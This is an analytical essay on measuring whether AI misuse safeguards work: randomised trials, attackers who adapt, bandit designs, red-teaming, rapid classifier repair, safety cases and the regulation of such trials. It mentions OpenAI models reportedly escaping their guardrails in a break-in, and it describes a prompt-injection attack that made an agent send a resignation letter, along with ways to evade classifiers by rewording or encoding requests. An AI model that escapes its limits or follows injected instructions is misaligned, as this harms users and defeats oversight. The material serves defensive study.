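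OpenAI changed the model, the monitoring and the users' controls together, so we can't tell from the record which change helped. That matters little for deciding whether to restore access to this model, but a great deal for the next one. The benefit may extend to new situations if the training reduced the model's tendency to exceed its instructions, but it may not if the monitor merely catches known kinds of failure. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi worries about the second possibility, arguing that repeatedly patching "the marginal issue" leaves the underlying misalignment in place.

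The apparent success also applied to only one model in one setting. A day after publishing its account, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* attributes the break-in to versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model running without their usual guardrails. OpenAI then paused much of its other work with tool-using models and assessed workloads one at a time before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

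Nearly all the evidence about these pauses comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They could make the next account of a pause much more informative by publishing the number of sessions and serious incidents before and after a change.

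## Which designs hold up better against adaptation?

A developer can redesign a trial to cope with attackers who move between arms or learn to get past the safeguard. Each redesign addresses only part of the problem, and most make the trial slower or less precise.

### Keeping an attacker's accounts together

Assigning linked accounts or whole organisations to the same arm reduces displacement but leaves fewer units to compare. A service with a million business users may serve only a few thousand organisations.

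Linking an actor's accounts reduces the error even when the links are incomplete. In the earlier example of an actor who makes one try from each of five accounts, assigning the accounts separately gave a measured fall of 80% when the true effect was 33%. If the developer links the first three accounts as one group and the last two as another, the measured fall at a 10% treatment share is 52%, the same as for an actor who makes three tries from one account and then two from another.

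A developer who can't link accounts well can vary the share of requests that get the safeguard across separate parts of the service. Suppose the developer randomly assigns countries to shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If every actor makes up to five tries, the proportion who never get an answer is 0%, 0.03%, 1%, 8% and 33% respectively. Comparing the 0% and 100% groups measures the effect of full rollout directly, provided that attackers don't use proxies to appear in another country. The 100% group is important because a straight line through the 50% and 75% results would predict 15% at full rollout, less than half the true figure. But there are few countries to assign, and they differ in many ways, so the estimated effect will be imprecise.

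Sometimes the developer doesn't want to treat everyone anywhere. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, show how to estimate the full-rollout effect from small shares without knowing who is linked to whom. If each outcome depends on combinations of at most β treated units, the average outcome at treatment share p is a polynomial:

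F(p) = c₀ + c₁p + c₂p² + … + c_β p^β

The full-rollout effect is F(1) − F(0). A baseline measurement and β stages are enough to fit the curve and extend it to p = 1. For actors with five tries, the proportion who get an answer is F(p) = 1 − (0.8p)⁵, so β is 5. Cortez and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn raising the share from 1% to 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% over five days. Adding the baseline gives six measurements, which would recover the 33% exactly if they contained no noise.

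The method is unusable here when the data are noisy, because extending a fifth-degree curve from 20% to 100% greatly magnifies errors. An error of one in a million in the success rate at the 5% stage would move the estimate by about 155 percentage points. If β is 1, the developer can multiply the change between 0% and 20% by five, which also multiplies the error by five. The method therefore suits weak, simple interference better than the interference caused by attackers who retry. It also assumes fixed links and excludes threshold effects, such as a seller who changes methods only after losing half of its accounts. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) combines staged increases with clustering and finds that assigning connected people together can improve the estimate.

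A developer can first check whether the arms interfere enough to justify these designs. Han, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, describe a LinkedIn test in which the difference between arms shrank as more people received the new version. They suggest competition as a plausible cause, because the new version gives less of an advantage when rivals have it too.

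In a safeguard trial, a shrinking difference between arms could also mean that attackers have learned. The more general of Han and colleagues' two tests can distinguish this learning from interference between accounts. It uses only accounts that stayed in the same arm through two stages, and checks whether their outcomes changed more when accounts linked to them entered the treatment arm. An attacker who learns on a single account doesn't produce this pattern. The test then repeats the calculation with the other accounts' assignments shuffled, to see how often chance alone would produce as strong a pattern. If the developer guesses the links wrongly, the test may miss interference but won't produce more false alarms. LinkedIn uses these methods to screen all its marketplace experiments.

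### Measuring how quickly the effect fades

None of these designs stops attackers from learning. The developer can measure how fast they learn by starting the safeguard on different dates for different randomly chosen groups and keeping a control arm throughout. In any week, the groups face the same news, school holidays and attack campaigns, but have had the safeguard for different lengths of time.

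Suppose the effect in the first group falls from 80% to 30% over eight weeks. The later groups help explain why:

| Group's starting week | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If attackers learn separately* | | | |
| Week 1 | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Week 5 | | 80% | 50% |
| Week 9 | | | 80% |
| *If attackers share what they learn* | | | |
| Week 1 | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Week 5 | | 50% | 30% |
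| Week 9 | | | 30% |

The first group's results are the same whether attackers learn separately or a workaround has spread. If they learn separately, the safeguard still works against newcomers and the developer may want to keep it, but if a workaround has spread, the safeguard has nearly stopped working against everyone. The drawback of separate estimates is that each group needs enough cases of its own, which for rare harm could mean hundreds of thousands of accounts per group.

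A long holdout can track the safeguard's effect after the rollout, but it becomes less reliable over time because attackers have a growing reason to look for the few unprotected accounts. With a 1% holdout, an attacker with 20 accounts has an 18% chance of having at least one in the holdout, and an attacker with 100 has a 63% chance. If attackers move their activity to these accounts, harm in the holdout rises and the safeguard seems to work better than it does. Assigning linked accounts to the same group and keeping the holdout list secret reduce this problem.

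### Why the winner after two weeks can be the wrong choice

Imagine that variant A cuts harm by 90% for two weeks and by 30% afterwards, once attackers have found a way round it. Variant B cuts harm by 60% for two weeks and then by 55%. A two-week trial picks A by a wide margin. If the underlying level of harm is constant, the average reductions over twelve weeks are

A: (2 × 90% + 10 × 30%) / 12 = 40%

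B: (2 × 60% + 10 × 55%) / 12 ≈ 56%

The developer should instead choose the variant with the lowest expected harm over the whole period it will be in use. Here A is better for periods of up to about four and a half weeks, and B is better for longer ones.

Running the trial for longer helps only if the developer also changes how it reads the results. After four weeks, A's average is still slightly higher, at 60% compared with 57.5% for B, but B is ahead by 25 percentage points over the last two weeks. The most recent weeks are usually a better guide to future results, though they contain fewer cases, and attackers may not have adapted yet if the treatment share is small.

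### Bandits that assume stable results

Bandit algorithms shift traffic toward better-performing variants as results come in. Thompson sampling, a common version, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each variant. For each new user, it draws one value at random from each range and assigns the variant with the highest value. As data accumulate, the ranges narrow and nearly all users get the variant that appears best.

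This works well if each variant's success rate is stable. With variants A and B, nearly all traffic would soon go to A. If attackers beat A after two weeks, its running average would take another two weeks to fall from 90% to the 60% recorded for B. If A had worked for ten weeks before failing, the delay would be ten weeks.

Bandits can fail even without an adversary. In *Best of Three Worlds*, Fiez, Nassif and colleagues (2024) tested two algorithms on marketing messages at Amazon, giving each algorithm half of the traffic. In one live test, Thompson sampling eventually gave nearly all its traffic to a message that the other algorithm had eliminated after two weeks. All the messages had begun to perform better just as Thompson sampling moved traffic to that one, so a general improvement looked like an advantage of that message.

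The other algorithm divides traffic equally and drops a variant once it is clearly behind. Fiez and colleagues compare variants by cumulative gain, the total number of successes each would have had with all the traffic. They estimate it by dividing each day's successes by the variant's share of traffic that day, which removes the distortion caused by changing shares. For example, 50 successes from a quarter of the traffic count as 200.

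However, Fiez and colleagues' guarantee that the best variant survives requires one variant to have the highest cumulative gain from the first day onwards. Variants A and B break that condition, because A leads for the first four weeks and B leads afterwards. With enough data, the algorithm would drop B within two weeks and never try it again. Fiez and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but accept it because the gaps between their messages stayed fairly constant. That is reasonable for advertising, because customers don't try to make the best message fail.

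### What adversarial bandits guarantee

Adversarial bandit algorithms do not require a variant's results to be stable. Exp3, the best-known family, keeps sending some traffic to every variant and gives extra weight to good results from variants it rarely uses, so it detects sooner when one of them has become the better choice.

The continued exploration also produces better data for statistical tests. In *Adversarial bandits for drawing generalizable conclusions in non-adversarial experiments*, Yang, Zhang and Rafferty used data from 22 homework experiments to simulate different ways of assigning pupils to conditions. In the seven experiments with the largest effects, Thompson sampling detected the difference 40% of the time, compared with 62% for equal assignment and 59 to 61% for three versions of Exp3. When there was no difference, Thompson sampling gave a false positive 8.7% of the time,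 compared with about 5% for the other methods. However, the Exp3 versions improved pupils' results only 12 to 24% as much as Thompson sampling did. The simulations did not include anyone who adapted, so they don't show how these methods perform against attackers.

Despite the name, the usual guarantee for adversarial bandits is weak when the adversary reacts. It limits *regret*, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, distinguish from *policy regret*. For safeguards, the two quantities are

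regret = actual harm − harm from the best fixed variant against the attacks that actually occurred

policy regret = actual harm − harm from the best fixed variant if the developer had used it from the start

Suppose a developer launches a strict classifier and attackers respond by organising. From the second week on, they cause 10 cases a week whichever variant is running, or 510 in the first year. If the developer had launched the lenient variant instead, the attackers would have lost interest and caused none. The ordinary regret is zero, because the lenient variant would also have let through 510 cases from the organised attackers. The policy regret is 510, because a lenient launch would have led to no cases. This adapts an example that Arora and colleagues use to prove that, against an adversary with unlimited memory, no bandit algorithm can guarantee that the average policy regret per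 round shrinks towards zero over time. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

Holding each variant for longer can partly solve the problem if attackers respond only to recent events. Arora and colleagues keep each choice for a block of rounds longer than the adversary's memory, and give the algorithm only the block's average result. If attackers respond to the last two weeks, the developer could keep each variant for six weeks, so that most of the block reflects settled behaviour. But this slows learning. Reducing the average gap from the best fixed choice to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many rounds with blocks, compared with about 100 times under a standard Exp3 guarantee. The assumption of a short memory is also often unrealistic, because attackers don't forget a published jailbreak after two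 weeks.

### Choosing for the attacker's best reply

Another approach accounts for the attacker's reaction when choosing a defence. In a Stackelberg, or leader–follower, game, the defender commits to a strategy, and the attacker observes it and picks the best reply. The defender therefore chooses the strategy that does best given that reply. The defender can also randomise, in which case the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome of each draw.

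*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games to allocate scarce oversight of AI systems. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles International Airport have used them to plan patrols. Real attackers will seldom know a developer's whole strategy, but Kim and colleagues argue that assuming they do is cautious, because a strategy that works when attackers can see part of it will probably also work when they see less.

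The next table applies the idea to variants A and B and adds a variant C. It shows how much harm remains out of 100 cases when attackers keep their old method, reword their requests or encode them, such as in a cipher.

| Safeguard | Old method | Rewording | Encoding | After the attacker's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
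| A or C at random, equal odds | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A short trial mainly measures the first column and favours A or C. If the developer must choose one safeguard, B is best once attackers adapt. The random mixture does slightly better, because whichever new method the attackers choose will usually fail half the time.

That advantage disappears if attackers can tell which variant they face. If each account keeps its variant for months, an attacker can test both methods, then reword requests on accounts with A and encode them on accounts with C. The remaining harm then rises to 70. Drawing a new variant for every request prevents this, but gives attackers a new chance each time they resend a request. If a rewording always gets past A and never past C, someone who sends it five times has a 97% chance of getting through at least once.

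Giving everyone the same variant and rotating it over time avoids these fresh chances until the next change. Unpredictability also helped inspectors in Chile and police in Rajasthan. But a developer can often run its safeguards together instead of rotating them. If it runs both A and C and blocks whatever either one flags, no more than 10 cases remain under any of the three methods. This uses more computing power and blocks more legitimate requests. Random mixtures make more sense for scarce resources, such as human reviewers.

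Payoffs also have to include harm to legitimate users. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models a conversation in which the attacker sees each answer before sending the next prompt. The defender scores −1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, so a chatbot that refuses everything gets the best possible score.

Delaying a safeguard's response, or making it less visible, makes it harder for attackers to learn what the safeguard detects. Services that automate Instagram accounts reacted to blocked follows but not to follows that Instagram quietly removed a day later. Delay is much less useful for dangerous information, because the user has already read the answer. It works better for account suspensions. If a developer suspends abusive accounts in weekly batches, an attacker who sent 140 requests that week can't easily tell which one led to the suspension.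 The abuse continues in the meantime, so delay is a poor choice where one success could be catastrophic.

### Giving the red team time to adapt

To fill in the other columns of the payoff table, the developer needs to know how well each variant holds up against people who have studied it. It can randomly assign experienced red-teamers to the variants, give every group the same number of hours and let them see the response to each attempt. Each person should attack only one variant, since what they learn from A may help them beat B. The developer should also record when each success occurred, because the total number of successes doesn't show whether a variant first failed on day one or day twenty.

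How long a test runs can decide its result. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute jailbroke Claude Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend the method to longer agent tasks. A one-day test would have found the single-exchange jailbreak but missed the one for agent tasks. In Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, somebody passed all eight levels within six days of the launch, according to The Decoder (2025). By then, participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge.

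Expert time is expensive, and differences in skill between small groups of experts can easily be mistaken for differences between safeguards. Automated attackers make it easier to give each arm an equally persistent opponent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one built for Atlas, a browser with an AI agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to plant malicious instructions in material the agent reads. The model tries an attack in a simulator, receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack before committing to it.

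A developer could train a separate attacker model against each variant, with the same computing budget for each. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. Results from this design might be somewhat pessimistic, since the attacker can see the agent's private reasoning and outsiders can't, but a person might still think of something that the model never tries.

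### Repairing quickly instead of finding a lasting winner

Variant A would be the better choice if the developer could replace it often enough. An equally effective replacement every two weeks would keep the average reduction at 90%, but a replacement every six weeks would lower it to 50%, which is below B's average. The lasting effect of any one safeguard then matters less than how quickly the developer can find and repair its failures.

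*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on six types of jailbreak. For each type, the researchers took a single successful example, used a language model to generate up to 1,000 similar ones, and retrained a classifier on them. Attacks of the same type then succeeded 99.6% less often, and new variations 93.6% less often. Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. Without them, the retrained classifier let through about 12% of attacks on average, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

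The researchers had chosen those variations in advance, so no attacker studied the repaired classifier and tried again. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the repair method may learn to exploit it.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports similar laboratory results. An existing classifier, LlamaGuard, stopped as few as 12% of attacks of a type missing from its training data. AdaptiveGuard recognised 96% of such attacks as unfamiliar and stopped all of them after a median of two updates. Learning new attacks can make a classifier worse at familiar ones. On a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms, AdaptiveGuard scored 85% after the updates on data like that used in its original training, and LlamaGuard scored 80%.

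*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, updates a small classifier that screens live requests to other models. Staff first confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and other models check the labels. For a new subject such as gambling, the harmless examples cover the same topic as the harmful ones, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the topic itself. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process.

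In two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Ming and colleagues also describe these as threats for which the system shipped an update, so the figure counts repairs, not attackers who gave up. They compare the updated classifier with others on test sets but report no control arm in live use.

Faster retraining helps much less if the developer is slow to notice the attack. In the earlier fifty-block example, an actor at full rollout needed about three days to find a workaround, after which the block rate fell from 80% to 10%. Suppose each repair restores the 80% block rate and the actor then starts looking for another workaround.

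| Time to notice the workaround | Average block rate, repair takes 3 days | Average block rate, repair takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40% | 52% |
| 14 days | 21% | 22% |

Rare harm is likely to fall in the second row. Sangfor's system alerts staff to a new kind of harmful content in live traffic only after it finds a cluster of at least 30 similar conversations. If a new type of serious misuse occurs five times a week, reaching 30 takes six weeks, even if the system recognises every case.

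OpenAI tries to avoid this wait by using its automated attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders do. After the attacker discovered a new class of attacks on Atlas, OpenAI trained the agent against them and gave the new version to all users. It doesn't report how much the update reduced successful attacks. It also expects nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

Peng and colleagues point out that rapid repair is best suited to misuse that takes many exchanges or does little damage each time. If one answer could help someone kill thousands of people, a repair the next day comes too late. A developer facing that danger needs a safeguard that withstands the strongest attack the developer can find before release, even if the safeguard blocks more legitimate requests.

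Staged rollout also slows deployment. A five-day rollout would cancel out most of the time Sangfor saved on retraining. The developer can shorten the rollout by checking the repaired classifier for false alarms on saved traffic, running a canary for a few hours and then releasing the classifier to everyone.

The developer could test whether fast repair is worth the trouble by randomising the repairs instead of the accounts. For each new low-risk attack, it would randomly decide whether to release the fix to everyone immediately or with the next weekly update, then count the harm from that attack over the following month. All accounts would have the same protection at any time, so attackers would gain nothing by switching between them. They could still switch from a repaired attack to one awaiting its fix, so the developer should also track total harm. At Sangfor's rate of 15 new threats in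 two months, the trial would include about 90 a year, enough to detect a large difference but probably not a small one.

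## Who is left unprotected, and what decision can a trial support?

A control arm shows what happens without the new safeguard, so the developer has to allow some harm that the safeguard might have prevented. In the misuse-classifier example, the control arm produced 40 harmful replies per 10,000 accounts and the strict variant produced 20. Giving everyone the strict variant from the first day would have prevented perhaps half of the control arm's harm.

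In a drug trial, the patients who go without the new drug bear the risk themselves and have agreed to take part. In a misuse trial, the attacker in the control arm benefits, and the victim may be a company that has never used the chatbot. Even if every user consented, including the attacker, that company would not have agreed to the risk.

### Choosing who goes without

The main argument for randomising is that nobody yet knows whether the safeguard works. Doctors call this equipoise, meaning uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. A safeguard can also do harm by blocking a nurse's question about overdoses or a security team's urgent repair. If it does more harm than good, the people in the control arm are better off without it.

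Developers usually begin with a small treatment share, which limits the harm from the safeguard's mistakes but leaves most people without its protection. Suppose a service has 30 million accounts, and the rare harm from the earlier example occurs once per 10,000 accounts in two weeks. Suppose also that the classifier halves that rate but wrongly blocks one account in 1,000.

| Accounts with the classifier | Preventable cases of harm | Accounts wrongly blocked |
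|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,485 | 300 |
| 50% | 750 | 15,000 |
| 99% | 15 | 29,700 |

Each design has a more than 80% chance of detecting that the classifier halves the harm, if accounts are independent and nobody switches arms. A developer that is mainly worried about the harm should therefore run a brief canary release to check for false blocks, then protect nearly everyone and keep a small, secret control arm.

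Limited capacity is another reason to randomise. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports a computing overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, so some were still unmonitored. If a developer can't cover everyone at first, choosing the first group at random leaves no more people unprotected than any other choice, and it lets the developer compare covered and uncovered accounts. But covering the riskiest accounts first would probably prevent more harm. A reasonable compromise is to cover the clearly risky accounts immediately and randomise among the rest, though the result then applies only to the randomised accounts.

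These arguments are much weaker when the harm is severe or irreversible. A developer that has good reason to think a safeguard prevents suicides shouldn't withhold it from a random tenth of users to measure the effect more precisely. The same applies to children, who can't meaningfully agree to the risk. Even for milder harms, the developer should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to end the trial early and extend the safeguard to the control arm.

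### Sorting harms by severity and frequency

| | Common enough to count | Too rare to count |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate and reversible | Randomised trial with a control arm | Shadow deployment and red-teaming, with a trial only of false blocks |
| Severe or irreversible | Protect everyone, and randomise only between safeguards that experts think equally good | Protect everyone, and rely on red-teaming and a safety case |

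Spam, fake engagement and sycophancy belong in the top left cell, because protecting some users two weeks late does limited damage and the developer can often remove the spam or correct the model afterwards. Replies to people in a mental-health crisis belong in the bottom left. Help with a biological weapon belongs in the bottom right, where a trial is hardest to justify and least informative.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter ailabwatch, treats misuse of models that developers run on their own servers as a lesser concern. It argues that small-scale misuse will probably occur and be noticed before large-scale misuse, and that the developer can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for cybercrime, where many people try and most attacks are small, but less reassuring when an attacker needs only a few answers, works in private and does no visible damage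 until the end.

### When nothing happens during the trial

Suppose the trial records no catastrophic misuse at all. If each of n independent accounts has the same probability p of causing such a case, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 471,000 treated accounts and no cases, the true rate could be as high as 6.4 per million. At that rate, a service with 100 million accounts would have about 640 catastrophes every two weeks.

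To lower the bound to one expected case per two weeks on that service, the developer would need 300 million accounts, three times as many as it has. A service of any other size would also need three times as many accounts as it has. The developer could instead protect everyone and wait six weeks, but by then it would already have made the decision that the trial was meant to inform.

The bound also assumes that the developer detects every case. If it detects only 60% of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n. If each actor owns ten accounts and treats them all alike, n is the number of actors, not accounts, so the bound is ten times as high.

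More importantly, the bound applies only to people who used the service during the trial. If a terrorist group opens its first account a month later, or somebody publishes a new jailbreak, we can't predict what happens next from the 471,000 accounts with no cases. And if the control arm also had no cases, the trial hasn't shown that the safeguard prevented anything.

### Where a trial fits in a safety case

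A developer guarding against rare, severe harm needs an argument that combines several kinds of evidence. A safety case can do this. It is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm.

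Before release, paid red-teamers try to get a representative set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long each success takes. Banning their accounts would slow the testing, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds the estimated time needed to get a new account to the recorded time.

The developer then estimates how many real attackers this extra time would deter. Suppose 100 novices a year start a dangerous project that takes 30 days with help from an unprotected model, and 40 of them are willing to spend that long. If 1% of those who finish succeed, the expected number of successes is 0.4 a year. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days and only 10 novices would spend 90 days, the expected number falls to 0.1. If 0.05 successes a year would happen without any AI, the safeguards reduce the risk added by the model from 0.35 to 0.05.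 The developer multiplies the remaining 0.05 by the damage per success and compares the result with its threshold.

A randomised trial can improve some of these inputs by showing what real users ask for, how many keep trying after a block and how quickly suspended users return. But most of the people it observes will be curious or mildly malicious. The final answer depends heavily on the estimate of how many would spend 90 days, which comes from experts' judgement. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

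The safety case continues after release. Red-teamers keep searching for weaknesses, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets. The developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that risk is heading towards the threshold. In one of the paper's simulations, risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a one-month response is fast enough.

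But the month begins only when the developer notices the problem, so a holdout that takes ten weeks to show a clear change would be too slow. Clymer and colleagues also say their argument is hard to make for harms that need few requests, and they leave harms that develop quickly as an open problem. A trial can't solve that problem, because it can measure harm only after it happens.

Within a safety case, a trial can support a decision to extend a safeguard, loosen one that blocks too many legitimate users, or choose between two variants. It can't by itself support a decision to release a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

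### What developers' frameworks ask for

Developers' rules rarely specify what evidence would be enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI also planned to publish reports on how well its safeguards work and use them in deployment decisions. Trial results would fit into such a report, but the standard doesn't specify whether halving misuse is sufficient. The ailabwatch newsletter also complains that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in.

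Other developers' rules have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

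Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of danger with a required level of protection. For example, a developer could promise that if a model can help novices write working malware, its safeguards will allow no more than 5 harmful replies per 10,000 accounts and withstand 50 hours of expert attack. A trial could test the limit on harmful replies, and red-teamers could test whether the safeguards withstand attack.

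California already requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices match the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

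### Which rules apply to the trial itself

The EU's AI Act has rules for testing AI on real people, but they probably don't cover most trials of misuse safeguards. Article 60 lets companies test "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, under real-world conditions. According to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), the company needs an approved testing plan and may test for up to six months, which can be extended once by another six. It must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Participants must give informed consent under Article 61 and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

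The testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended them to high-risk AI in certain regulated products. It also postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

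A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, and Article 60 concerns tests before a system goes on the market. A developer trying a new classifier on an existing chatbot therefore seems to fall outside it. Several cases are less clear:

- A recruitment company may build a high-risk system on the same chatbot, so that its applicants end up in the developer's trial.
- A developer may give an unreleased model to 1% of customers, which could count as a test or as placing the model on the market.
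- The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among those the EU postponed, so it is uncertain how Article 60 works before December 2027.

If Article 60 did apply, it would suit these trials poorly. Attackers would refuse consent or withdraw as soon as the safeguard blocked them, and nobody can reverse an answer that a user has already read. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* exempts law enforcement from seeking consent when doing so would prevent the test, but mentions no similar exemption for a company testing safeguards against criminals. It also says that consent to a test is separate from consent to the use of personal data, so data-protection law applies either way.

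Another provision could make some control arms illegal. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans providers from offering systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. An image service could still compare two adequate safeguards, but it couldn't leave a control arm without one. The EU also says adequate safeguards must demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, which a trial of two adequate variants could help to show.

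Research-ethics rules leave a similar gap. American federal rules on human subjects mainly cover research that the government funds or conducts, so a company's private product test usually falls outside them, though a university's own rules may apply if its researchers take part. The federal rules generally require informed consent and review by an ethics board, which can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. It is unclear how a board would judge a safeguard trial, because "minimal risk" normally refers to the participants, while the worst harm from such a trial falls on people outside it. A developer could at least state in its terms that it tests safeguards on random groups, and have people outside the product team review each trial.

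### Letting outsiders check without telling attackers

If a developer announces a trial in advance, attackers learn that some accounts lack the safeguard. They learn more if the developer publishes the classifier's threshold or the attacks the classifier missed. But if the developer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it changed the outcome measure halfway through or reported only the trials that went well.

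Some of this conflict disappears with time. Facebook and its university partners published the Instagram trial, including how they had set the thresholds, the year after they ran it. A developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of its trial plan at the start. The hash reveals nothing useful about the plan, but once the plan is released, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed. A developer could still hash several plans and release only the convenient one, unless it also publishes a numbered list of all its trials.

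For a safeguard still in use, giving auditors confidential access is a better compromise. Auditors would need the original plan, a record of which arm each account was assigned to, the case counts in each arm and a sample of conversations that no detector flagged. They could then publish the estimated effect, its margin of error and any departures from the plan, without saying how the safeguard works. Users' conversations are private too, so auditors should inspect the sample on the developer's systems with names removed.

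Auditors chosen and paid by the developer may hesitate to publish bad news. Under the 2026 regulation, the EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts and auditors for the AI systems it supervises, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, and must respect business secrets when it gives other parties access to its files.

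Separate draft rules cover evaluations of the models themselves. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes access to source code and model weights, criteria for experts' independence and protection for the confidentiality of evaluations. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* says the draft also sets out how to select the experts. The experts could use the source code and weights to study the safeguard, but to check a trial they would also need its assignment records and case counts.
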